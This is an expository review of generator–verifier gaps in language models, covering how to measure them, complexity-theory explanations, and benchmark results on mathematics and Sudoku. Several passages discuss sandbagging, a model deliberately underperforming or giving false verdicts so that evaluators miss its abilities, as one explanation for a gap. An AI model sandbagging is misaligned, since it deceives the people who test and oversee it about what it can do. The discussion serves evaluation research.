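# Generator–verifier gaps in language models as evidence about hidden capability

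## What the gap is and why it is read as a sign of hidden ability

A generator–verifier gap is a difference between how well a language model answers a set of questions and how well it judges answers supplied to it for the same questions. For example, a model can be asked to name the capital of France, or to say whether "Paris" is correct. Models are usually better at judging. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as the recurring finding of a large literature, and likens it to the difference between recall and recognition in memory. Engineers use the gap by sampling many answers from a model and keeping the ones that pass its own check. The gap also matters for assessing everything a model can do, because a model that recognizes answers it never gives may have abilities that its ordinary output does not show.

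Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, and BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers. But when the researchers showed it "Volvo Buses" and asked whether that was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 0.980.

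The rest of the figures from the same case cast doubt on the tempting inference that the model knew the answer all along and so could have given it. If the inference is right, a test that records only a model's answers understates its ability, and one may wonder whether the model was holding back.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true |
|---|---|---|---|
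| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 |

The model rated the wrong answer "BMW Group" exactly as highly as the right one. It would accept nearly any answer that mentioned BMW or Volvo, so its approval of "Volvo Buses" is weak evidence that it knew who makes the bus. It also sampled plain "Volvo", which the researchers counted as correct. The inference to hidden ability still has some support, because Gekhman and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information (here, whether an answer is correct) from a model's internal states. The probe scored both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so the model's internal states did separate Volvo from BMW, which neither its answers nor its verdicts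 did reliably.

### Terms

Generation means producing an answer to a question when no candidate answer is supplied. Verification means judging whether a supplied candidate is correct, without seeing a reference answer. A generator–verifier gap exists when a model verifies better than it generates on the same questions. In a reverse gap, the model generates correct answers more reliably than it judges them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) cites as an example the "generative AI paradox" of Peter West and colleagues, who documented cases where models seem to create better than they understand. Judging does not have to be easier than generating, even in principle. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of evaluating a plan to solve climate change, which may require answering economic questions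 as hard as the original one.

Hidden capability is an ability that a model has but does not show in its ordinary output, whatever the reason. Elicitation is the attempt to bring out such abilities by prompting, sampling or training. Hidden knowledge is a narrower and more technical term, which Gekhman and colleagues use for cases where a model's internal states rank answers better than its observable outputs do.

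### Three explanations of a gap

If a model really does verify better than it generates, one explanation is that the answer is hard to find. In factoring, the standard example, anyone who can multiply can check whether two primes give a certain 200-digit number, but being able to multiply is almost no help in finding the primes. The relevant quantity is search difficulty, meaning how unlikely a model is to reach a correct answer per attempt when it is trying. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that any verifier can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the two differ in how much work the search takes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that, for one way of building a verifier out of a language model, the model can verify correct responses accurately while remaining unable to generate them. Under this explanation,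 "it could have answered" is true only in the sense that the model could find the answer given enough attempts.

Another possibility is that the model has stored the answer but fails to retrieve it. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person cannot recall a familiar word until someone else says it. They also cite the linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows of a language) and performance (how the speaker uses it on a given occasion). The Volvo case may be an example of failed retrieval. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and that association could push the answer towards BMW even if the model had stored usable information about the bus during training.

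The remaining explanation is sandbagging, where the model performs below its ability on purpose. It could have written the right answer on an ordinary attempt but wrote something else. To study what sandbagging looks like, researchers have built models that do it.

"Hidden" fits the last two of these, in different senses. When retrieval fails, the knowledge is hidden from the model as much as from its users, though nobody concealed it. When a model withholds effort, the ability is available to the model and hidden only from the people testing it. When the answer is merely hard to find, the model can visibly check answers but has no hidden ability to produce one.

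An observer who sees only a wrong answer and a correct verdict cannot tell these cases apart. This ambiguity was already present in early work by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained models to summarize texts, judge whether a summary had flaws, and describe those flaws. The models were better at judging than at describing, and Saunders and colleagues concluded that large models "may still have relevant knowledge they cannot or do not articulate as critiques". "Cannot" and "do not" are very different claims about a model, and the size of the gap does not show which is true.

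### Comparing two accuracies

The obvious way to measure a gap is to score generation and verification separately, then subtract. Generation is usually scored by the pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) estimates it by sampling 64 answers to each problem and taking the fraction that are correct.

Verification is measured with two rates because a judge can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Their mean is the balanced accuracy, which is 50% at chance. Averaging the two rates prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting everything. If 90% of the candidates are correct, such a judge is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

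In the Volvo table, with a cut-off of 0.5, the model accepts both correct answers and rejects two of the four wrong ones. Its true positive rate is 100%, its true negative rate is 50% and its balanced accuracy is 75%, compared with a pass rate of just over 1%. Most of this roughly 74-point difference is an artefact.

The two scores can't be compared directly because guessing gets 50% on yes/no judgments but close to 0% on open questions. Suppose a model verifies with 60% balanced accuracy and generates with a 10% pass rate, a raw gap of 50 points. If the model can reliably judge a share *k* of the candidates and guesses on the rest, its verification accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. Setting this equal to 60% gives *k* = 20%, which reduces the gap to 10 points. On a 50-question test, even that gap could be due to chance, since random guessing gets 30 or more answers right about 10% of the time.

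Davidson and colleagues build a correction into their measure. They subtract from the verification score whatever a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. If half the candidates are wrong, they subtract 0.5; if only a tenth are wrong, they subtract 0.9, because a judge that always answered "correct" would score that much. (The corrected score is still not on the same scale as a pass rate. With half the candidates wrong it cannot exceed 0.5, so a perfect verifier and a perfect generator would get different marks.)

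Their own results show why the correction is needed. They asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models for old stock index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers, and then asked them to judge true and false versions of the same facts. The full-size model generated 45% correctly and verified with 73% balanced accuracy, a raw gap of 28 points. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest version, generated nothing correctly and verified with 39% balanced accuracy, a raw gap of 39 points. Nano's verdicts were less accurate than random guessing, which would score 50%, yet the raw gap would suggest that this model, the weakest in the family, has the most unexpressed knowledge. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because Nano declined most of the generation questions about less widely reported facts but never declined to give a verdict.

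Some gaps remain after the correction. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right final score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is 84%, which the know-or-guess calculation converts to 68%, still well above the 50% of scores it produced correctly.

### The choice of wrong candidates

A verification score also depends on which wrong answers the judge has to reject. Davidson and colleagues give the example of "The capital of France is Banana", which is much easier to reject than "The capital of France is London". A judge that accepts any city and rejects everything else would have a balanced accuracy of 100% when tested on "Paris" and "Banana". Tested on "Paris" and "London", it would accept both and score 50%, which is no better than chance.

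So rejecting a wrong answer is poor evidence of knowing the right one. Gemma easily rejected Stellantis as the maker of the bus. Gekhman and colleagues warn that candidates drawn at random will mostly be this easy to reject, so they take theirs from the model's own samples, which is how the list came to include a plausible error like "BMW". They point out that if the list had held only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", every scoring method they tried would have given much the same ranking.

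Even when all the errors are sincere attempts, how easily a judge detects them depends on which model made them. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the judges rejected a substantially smaller share of the wrong answers (the true negative rate) and accepted only a slightly larger share of the correct ones (the true positive rate). Because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, a verification score depends on both the judge and the answers being judged, and two studies that report "80% verification accuracy" may have measured quite different things.

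### Selection gain

The other way to measure a gap is to ask whether the model's verdicts are of any use to it. Sample many answers, let the model judge each one, throw away those it rejects, and see how much accuracy rises among the rest. The rise is the selection gain. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap itself this way, as the expected score of the filtered or reweighted answers minus the expected score of the original ones. For a single question with pass rate *p*, true positive rate *TPR* and true negative rate *TNR*, accuracy after filtering is, for a large sample,

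*p* · *TPR* / (*p* · *TPR* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *TNR*)).

If the earlier model with a 10% pass rate and 60% balanced accuracy accepts 60% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers it keeps 6 of the 10 correct ones and 36 of the 90 wrong ones. Accuracy among the answers it keeps is 6 in 42, or about 14%, so the raw gap of 50 points corresponds to a selection gain of about 4 points. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often gains nothing, so the selection gain already corrects for chance. The model's own errors also serve as the wrong candidates, so plausible ones don't have to be constructed separately.

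Another reason Saunders and colleagues preferred selection is that it controls for question difficulty. A judge that has learned only which questions are hard can score well on a test of easy and hard questions by rejecting answers to the hard ones, since most of those answers are wrong. Knowing which questions are hard does not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

Selection gain also has limits. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point however well it judges, so Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. A more serious limit for studying hidden capability is that selection can only choose among answers the model has produced. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples, so no filter could have recovered it from them. Selection gain can therefore be zero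 even when the model has some hidden knowledge, while a raw comparison can show a large gap when the model has hardly any.

A gain can also reveal nothing that the model's answers didn't already show. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) exploit the gap by majority vote, sampling many solutions and treating the most common final answer as correct. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, a vote with enough samples will almost always pick the right answer. Accuracy rises by nearly 60 percentage points without any separate act of recognition, and nothing was hidden, because the right answer was already the model's most frequent output.

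### Facts, computations and taste

Davidson and colleagues rightly object that people speak of "the" gap when they mean several phenomena. They distinguish three kinds by what the model has to judge. Factual gaps are between recalling a fact, such as a name, date or score, and recognizing it. Researchers can check the answers objectively and, at least in principle, trace the ability to particular training texts. Computational gaps arise where finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as in mathematics, programming and puzzles. These answers are also right or wrong, but the skill seems to draw on a large and scattered body of training examples. Aesthetic gaps are like that of a reader who can tell great prose from mediocre prose but cannot write great prose. *Rubric Curriculum RL* suggests that the gap is wider for creative work because it has to be both good and new. But researchers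 cannot compute true positive rates without an agreed standard of correctness, so what follows covers only factual and computational gaps.

Gaps on proofs and programs tend to suggest a different explanation from gaps on factual questions. A proof or program can take many steps, any of which can go wrong, so the difficulty of search alone can open a wide gap. Naming the maker of a bus takes only a few words, and a model that has never encountered the fact can't work it out by reasoning harder. A real gap on such a question points more towards storage and retrieval. Withheld effort could produce either kind of gap.

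## Theory: why recognizing an answer can be easier than finding it

### Checking and finding

Factoring shows how quickly the work of finding a solution can outgrow the work of checking it. One multiplication confirms that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, but someone who has only the number and tries each prime in turn needs 23 divisions to find 83. With two 500-digit primes, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method could recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time, even though many methods are much faster than trying each prime.

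Another standard example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and a Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along those lines that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed trip through ten points only requires confirming that it lists every point once and that the ten lines it uses exist. But ten points allow 181,440 round trips, and only one of them may follow lines that exist. With 20 points, there are 20 lines to check and about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips. Some methods rule out many trips at once, but the worst-case running time of every known method still grows exponentially with the number of points.

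Computer scientists place such problems in the class NP, where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube). The class P contains the problems a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that some NP problems are not in P, but nobody has proved it. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is among the hardest in NP, because a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for all the others, including Sudoku on grids of any size. Factoring may be easier, and the main evidence that it is hard is that people have long looked for a fast method without finding one.

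The theory is about worst cases and how the work grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't explain why a particular model fails a particular question. Many large graphs have cycles that are easy to find, and the questions on a benchmark have a fixed size. A laptop can try all 181,440 round trips through ten points in well under a second, so a model that fails on a ten-point graph doesn't fail because the problem is intractable. It either lacks a workable method or doesn't use one. The theory does give a reason to expect, in general, that an ability to check answers will not come with a fast way of finding them.

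### Writing from left to right

A language model has a further constraint because it writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can easily produce such sentences by choosing the primes first, multiplying them, and printing the product before its factors. A language model that receives the prompt has to find the primes from the product. Cao and Vempala show that if factoring is as hard as people assume, such models must fail once the numbers pass a certain size.

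Hamiltonian cycles have the same difficulty. Suppose a model has written the first three points of a trip. A fourth point is acceptable only if some route from it visits all the remaining points and returns to the start, and deciding whether one exists is nearly the same problem as the original. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a general result by Lin and colleagues. For some formal languages, a computer can score a complete sequence quickly, but even approximating the correct probability of the next token is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

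*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P and NP differ, there is an efficient language model and a quick yes/no test for which no efficient token-by-token model can produce exactly those outputs of the first model that pass the test. This may not hold for many practical tests. A model that writes out its working before answering can backtrack from dead ends, which helps on small problems, but on large NP-hard problems the working would have to become impossibly long unless P equals NP.

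Even a model that gives the right answer a higher probability than any other complete answer may fail to write it. Suppose a model starts its answer with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A it chooses evenly among three continuations, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 20%. After B it always continues the same way, so the answer that starts with B is the most probable, at 40%. A program that always takes the most probable next word will start with A and miss that answer. Four complete answers are easy to compare, but the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that finding the most probable complete sequence can remain hard even when every next-token probability is quick to compute. Sampling would help in this example because it would produce the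 most probable answer 40% of the time.

The main theorem of Cao and Vempala is consistent with a lasting gap. They prove, for recurrent neural networks, that minimizing next-token error at a suitable size yields a model whose output over any stretch of *k* tokens is almost impossible for a small checking network to tell apart from the training text. So if the training text contains correct derivations, and a small network can spot incorrect ones, the model will learn to write correct derivations nearly all the time. But although the size of the model in their proof grows only polynomially with *k*, the bound on its running time grows exponentially. That is enough time to factor a number by trying every possibility, so the theorem is compatible with factoring being hard. Real models have much less time per token, and nothing guarantees that their training reaches the minimum error for their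 size.

### How many attempts an answer takes

A model that samples answers is searching for a correct one, and its pass rate *p* determines how long the search takes. If attempts are independent, the first correct answer takes 1/*p* attempts on average. The chance of at least one correct answer in *N* attempts, which researchers call coverage, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. At a pass rate of 1%, the first correct answer takes 100 attempts on average. Coverage reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299.

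These formulas apply to one question at a time, and using a benchmark's average pass rate can give badly wrong predictions. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The model's measured pass rates on the individual problems give only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. More sampling mainly helps with problems of middling difficulty.

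Sampling also cannot establish that a pass rate is zero. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, so the probability of that exact answer was probably below 0.3%, since at 0.3% there would be only about a 5% chance of 1,000 straight failures. But the same result is consistent with a probability of one in 2,000 or one in a billion. If someone were willing to draw a few thousand samples, it would be reasonable to say that the model could have answered in the first case, but very strange to say so in the second. In both cases, someone or something would also have to recognize the right answer when it came up.

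### What the candidate gives away

A verification test removes the search, because whoever wrote the test has already found the answer and shows it to the model. One can measure this help in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a ten-point graph has exactly one Hamiltonian cycle, picking it out of the 181,440 possible round trips takes about 17.5 bits, and showing the model that cycle supplies all of those bits. The model then has to answer only "correct" or "incorrect", which is at most one bit. Similarly, if a model writes an answer 1% of the time, showing it that answer supplies about 6.6 bits.

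So a model that can correctly judge a complete answer may still have no way to construct one, though it could if it could also judge partial answers. If a model could reliably judge claims like "some Hamiltonian cycle in this graph begins 0, 9, 5", it could build the cycle one point at a time, using at most a few dozen verdicts for ten points. If it could judge whether a number has a factor below some limit, it could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range. But these partial judgments, like generation, are hard because the model isn't given the rest of the answer.

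### Finding the answer with an imperfect verifier

If a model can check complete answers, we can sample answers until one passes. How well this works depends on the verifier's errors, and a verifier that scores well on a balanced test may still be far too inaccurate for this use.

Suppose a model has a pass rate of 1%, and as a judge it accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 90%. Out of 10,000 sampled answers, 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. The model accepts 90 of the correct answers and 990 of the wrong ones, so only about 8% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it rejected 99.9% of wrong answers, it would accept only about 10 of them, and about 90% of the accepted answers would be correct. Raising the original judge's true positive rate to 100% instead would increase the share only to about 9%.

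The rarer a model's correct answers are, the more reliable its verdicts must be to help find one. With a pass rate of 1%, the odds that an answer is correct are 1 to 99 before any check. The judge is nine times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, so acceptance multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. To reach even odds, the judge would have to be 99 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. With a pass rate of one in a million, it would have to be about a million times as likely.

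More attempts do not fix this. Iyengar derives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer when a program takes *N* samples and submits one at random from those that the verifier accepts. If *s* is the share of all samples that the verifier accepts, the chance is

(*p* · *TPR* / *s*) · (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *N* does not appear in it. With the numbers above, the formula gives:

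| Attempts | At least one correct answer | Submits a correct one (rejects 90% of wrong answers) | Submits a correct one (rejects 99.9% of wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 8% | 57% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 8% | 90% |

After 1,000 attempts, the model has almost certainly written the right answer at least once, but with the weaker verifier it still submits a wrong one 11 times out of 12. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue more generally that a verifier's false acceptances cap the accuracy of this method, however much compute is used. They also found that when a wrong answer carries a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

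Having the model check each answer several times helps less than it would if its mistakes were independent, because an answer that looks right once tends to look right again. With independent mistakes, requiring three acceptances in a row would raise the share of correct answers from 8% to about 88%. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the benchmark, were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. He also shows that a majority vote of judges can lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. This share would fall slightly if voting raised the acceptance of correct answers from 90% to 100% but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 10% to 12%. He found that real judges met the condition for such a fall on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

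Picking the highest-scoring answer, instead of any acceptable one, has its own risk. In a toy experiment with four-step arithmetic programs, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, used a simple learned judge that scored programs only by their length and which operations they contained. The quality of its picks peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell, because a larger pool contained more programs that scored well but didn't work. When a verifier ran the programs instead, the picks kept improving. The learned judge was deliberately crude, and in a larger version of the experiment its picks levelled off instead of getting worse.

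Coverage can also far exceed selection accuracy in practice. With enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produces at least one correct answer to 98% of the MATH problems in Iyengar's data, but the accuracy of a majority vote over its samples levels off near 43%. On most of the problems the vote gets wrong, the model did write a correct answer, but it wasn't the most common one.

### Learning to verify without learning to generate

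The arguments so far allow for a model that verifies well and generates badly. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Noam Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can exist even when it judges answers by the same probabilities it uses to generate them, and they train a model that does this.

Their subject is reward models, which score a language model's responses. One kind, the implicit reward model, reads the score off the language model's own probabilities. If *x* is the question, *y* is a response, π_ref is the original model and π is the model after training, the score is

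*r*(*x*, *y*) = β · ln( π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*) ),

where β is a positive constant. A response scores highly if training has made the model more likely to write it. It therefore seems that such a model could learn to recognize correct responses only by learning to produce them. Other researchers had suggested this extra burden as the reason why implicit reward models often judge less accurately than reward models with a separate scoring component.

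The theorem shows that the burden doesn't exist. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score every correct response at least δ higher than every wrong one even if its total probability of writing a correct response is at most exp(δ/β) times what it was before training. Their proof constructs such a model by multiplying the original model's probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), leaving the wrong ones unchanged, and rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Rescaling changes every score by the same amount, so each correct response still scores exactly δ higher than each wrong one.

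For example, if the original model writes a correct response once in a million attempts and the multiplier is 10, the new model writes one about once in 100,000 attempts. Yet it ranks every correct response above every wrong one, which is perfect accuracy, because its scores depend on how much each probability has changed rather than on how large it is. Razin and colleagues also state the result in terms of question length. They call a model an efficient generator if its chance of a correct response shrinks no faster than polynomially as the question gets longer. If the original model isn't an efficient generator, the new model can be a perfect verifier and still not be an efficient generator.

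The theorem shows that this combination is possible, not that training tends to produce it. The multiplier can also be large. With β = 0.01, the value used in the main experiments, a margin of 0.1 allows the probability of a correct response to grow by a factor of about 22,000. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ordinary training makes generation lag behind verification.

Razin and colleagues ran that experiment on Hamiltonian cycles with Pythia-1B, an openly available model with about a billion parameters. They generated random graphs of 10 points, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing, each with at least one cycle. For every graph they supplied one ordering of the points that formed a cycle and one that did not, and they trained the model to score the valid ordering higher. On the test graphs, the trained model did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a reward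 model with a separate scoring component. But when they asked the model to write a cycle for each graph, it did not produce a single valid one, even for the training graphs. These results held across three training runs and were similar for graphs of 8 and 12 points and for other training settings.

Training rewarded this model only for scoring valid cycles above invalid orderings, which raises the probability of writing the valid ones relative to the others. Nobody trained it to hold back or gave it a reason to. Failed retrieval is also a poor explanation, because the test graphs were random and the model had no stored answers to retrieve. A model can therefore verify answers almost perfectly and still generate no correct ones without withholding effort, so this pattern alone doesn't show that another model is sandbagging.

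The researchers took one sample per graph, so zero successes in 1,200 attempts puts the average pass rate below about 0.25% but doesn't show that the model can never find a Hamiltonian cycle. Choosing the better of two orderings is also easier than judging one alone, and random guessing would be right half the time. How impressive 99.3% is depends on the invalid orderings, since one that uses six missing lines is easier to spot than one that uses a single missing line. The researchers also did not train the model to write cycles, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model of this size could learn to.

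### When checking is as hard as finding

Factors and Hamiltonian cycles are easy to check because the answer carries its own evidence. Many answers do not.

One such answer is that something does not exist. Anyone can prove that a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle by showing the cycle, but the answer "there is no cycle" gives a checker nothing to inspect, and the checker may have to rule out every possible route. Similarly, one counterexample refutes the claim that a program never crashes or that a conjecture always holds, but failing to find one proves little. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs co-NP, and most believe that it differs from NP. If so, there is no general way to write a short proof that a graph has no Hamiltonian cycle. Some cases are easier, such as showing that a number is prime, which quick tests can do without searching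 for factors. But judging the answer "no" to a yes/no question is generally the same task as answering the question, so if a model does better at one than the other, the likely causes are the wording or a bias towards one verdict.

Verification has a less clear advantage for long proofs. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes generation as finding a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, and verification as checking a given chain. The checker doesn't have to find the chain, which helps when the proof depends on an unusual idea. But every step has to hold, so small errors add up for both the writer and the checker. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will write a correct 50-step proof only 36% of the time, and a judge that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps will accept only 36% of correct 50-step proofs. The judge must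 also catch wrong proofs, which may have a single bad step among 49 good ones. Formal proof checkers avoid the problem by applying fixed rules to each step, but they need the proof in a formal language.

Researchers often compare only the final answer with a known one instead of checking the steps, so a solution with flawed reasoning can be marked correct. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared this automatic marking with marking by hand and found that some solutions had the right final answer but flawed reasoning. These cases persisted as the number of samples increased and were more common on harder benchmarks.

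Isolated facts carry no evidence of their own truth, since nothing about the name "Volvo Buses" shows that the company made the B58. Complexity theory therefore gives no reason to expect a gap on factual questions. Davidson and colleagues note that an earlier evaluation of Alibaba's Qwen-2 found no gap on the factual questions in the Natural Questions benchmark. But they measured gaps on factual questions in leading commercial models, so they do not conclude that such gaps are absent in general.

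Finally, a model can check answers to some questions only by solving them again, as with the sum of 100 numbers. Checking the last digit exposes some errors, but confirming a total requires adding the numbers. Suppose a model gets such sums right 40% of the time, and judges a candidate by redoing the sum and comparing. It accepts a correct candidate whenever it gets the sum right, so its true positive rate is 40%. If its errors are scattered, it will almost never reach the same wrong total twice, so its true negative rate is close to 100%. Its balanced accuracy is then about 70%, a raw gap of 30 points over the pass rate, even though the model does the same thing in both tests. The know-or-guess calculation correctly converts the 70% back to 40%, leaving no gap. But if the model makes the same mistake every time it goes wrong, it will accept that wrong total 60% of the time. Its true negative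 rate and its balanced accuracy on its own answers both fall to 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

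## Benchmark tests in mathematics and puzzles

### School mathematics

In theory, a model can verify answers far better than it generates them, but theory doesn't determine how large the difference is in practice. In work first posted in December 2024, Song and colleagues measured the selection gain of 21 models on GSM8K, a benchmark with 1,320 grade-school word problems in its test set. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and then judged each answer once. The researchers used base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions, because that further training sometimes already includes rounds of self-improvement.

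The researchers asked the model for verdicts in several ways. In the quickest, the model immediately answered "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability it gave to "Correct" was the score. In another, it wrote a justification of up to 50 words before its verdict. The researchers also ran knockout tournaments in which the model repeatedly picked the better of two answers. The table shows gains in percentage points for Qwen-1.5, a model family Alibaba released in February 2024.

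| Parameters | Accuracy | Gain, immediate verdict (top fifth kept) | Gain, verdict after justification | Gain, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.31% | −1.42 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.81% | 2.70 | 1.58 | −0.44 |
| 4 billion | 50.21% | 4.63 | 2.36 | 2.08 |
| 7 billion | 53.17% | 7.42 | 4.07 | 3.59 |
| 14 billion | 63.87% | −5.61 | 1.79 | 3.16 |
| 32 billion | 70.25% | −1.98 | 3.07 | −1.03 |
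| 72 billion | 74.55% | 4.75 | 3.55 | 6.40 |

The largest model gained 2 to 6 points, depending on the method, and the smallest gained almost nothing from any of them. These gains are real, but they don't suggest that the models could recognize a lot of mathematics they weren't using.

How a model was asked to check answers mattered about as much as its size. The 14-billion-parameter model lost more than 5 points with immediate verdicts and gained 3 with the tournament. Different methods also caught different errors, so requiring an answer to pass several of them often helped. Qwen-2 72B (June 2024) gained 2.5 points with the best of three methods and 3.7 with all three together. A small gain from one prompt can therefore understate what a model can recognize.

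Larger models didn't consistently gain more points, partly because they had fewer errors left to remove, but they generally removed a larger share of those errors. When the models wrote a justification before the verdict, the gain rose from about 4% of the possible improvement for the 1.8-billion-parameter model to 22% for the largest, with a dip at 14 billion. All 21 models date from 2023 or 2024, and their accuracies are now out of date.

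### A puzzle that is easy to check

Song and colleagues expected a bigger gap on Sudoku, because solving it is NP-hard when the grid can be any size, while checking a finished grid is easy. They used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, where each row, column and quadrant must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.82% of them per attempt, and selecting answers by its own verdicts nearly tripled its accuracy, adding 16.99 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models solved between 0.6% and 2.1%, and selection changed their accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

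Size alone didn't guarantee an improvement either. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024, went from 1.7% to about 7%. Llama 3 70B, released three months earlier, went from 1.6% to 0.8%, so its verdicts made its results worse.

The researchers suggest that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning and planning, though they describe this explanation as mostly after the fact. Most models have probably seen many worked checks of school mathematics in training but very few of Sudoku grids, so a small model has not learned a routine for checking them. The check is simple but long, because the judge has to confirm that the grid keeps every clue and then check four rows, four columns and four quadrants. If it judges each of those 12 groups correctly 90% of the time, it will check a correct grid without a false alarm only 28% of the time.

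The smaller models must have barely distinguished correct grids from wrong ones. If the puzzles were all equally hard, a judge that accepted 80% of correct grids and rejected 80% of wrong ones would have raised a 2% pass rate to about 7.5%. By the same calculation, Qwen-2 72B was about 3.6 times as likely to accept a correct grid as a wrong one. That produced a large gain, but about three quarters of the grids it accepted were still wrong, and a few lines of code would have rejected all of these.

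As with the ten-point graphs, the models didn't fail because the puzzles were intractable. Only 288 completed 4-by-4 grids exist, so a program can try them all instantly. (The earlier result that Qwen-2 showed no gap on Natural Questions also comes from this study.)

### Using up the gain

If a model judges answers using information it doesn't use to produce them, training it on the answers it accepts should teach it to use that information when answering. Song and colleagues trained four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters this way. In each round, the model answered problems, judged its answers and trained on the ones it accepted. The selection gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and after four on MATH, a harder benchmark of competition problems. Larger models did not take noticeably longer than smaller ones.

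So these models could bring out little hidden capability by judging their own answers. With this kind of verdict, their gains had started at between 2 and 4 points. Part of the apparent improvement was also not mathematical. After the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than their selection gain could account for, because they had learned to put the answer in the format that the marking program required. They had already been giving some right answers that the program didn't count, which is a trivial form of hidden capability.

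The gain also disappears when a model's verdicts come to agree with its wrong answers, so its disappearance does not show that no hidden capability was left. Over the rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model got at least one correct answer more often when given few attempts but less often when given many, so it was losing right answers that it had previously found occasionally. This loss occurred when Qwen-1.5 72B judged the training answers, but not when the researchers selected them using the true solutions. The model had been producing rare right answers, but they were not picked out because the verdicts were imperfect.

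A model that deliberately avoided the right answer in every sample, or gave false verdicts, would show no selection gain even in the first round. A gain that runs out after three rounds shows only the limit of what the model can find among its own samples by using its own verdicts.

### Judges that solve the problem again

Zhou and colleagues (September 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 2,347 mathematics problems from eight benchmarks. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024). For each problem, each judge saw four correct and four wrong solutions from each model that wrote answers, where possible. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the models' average pass rate on it.

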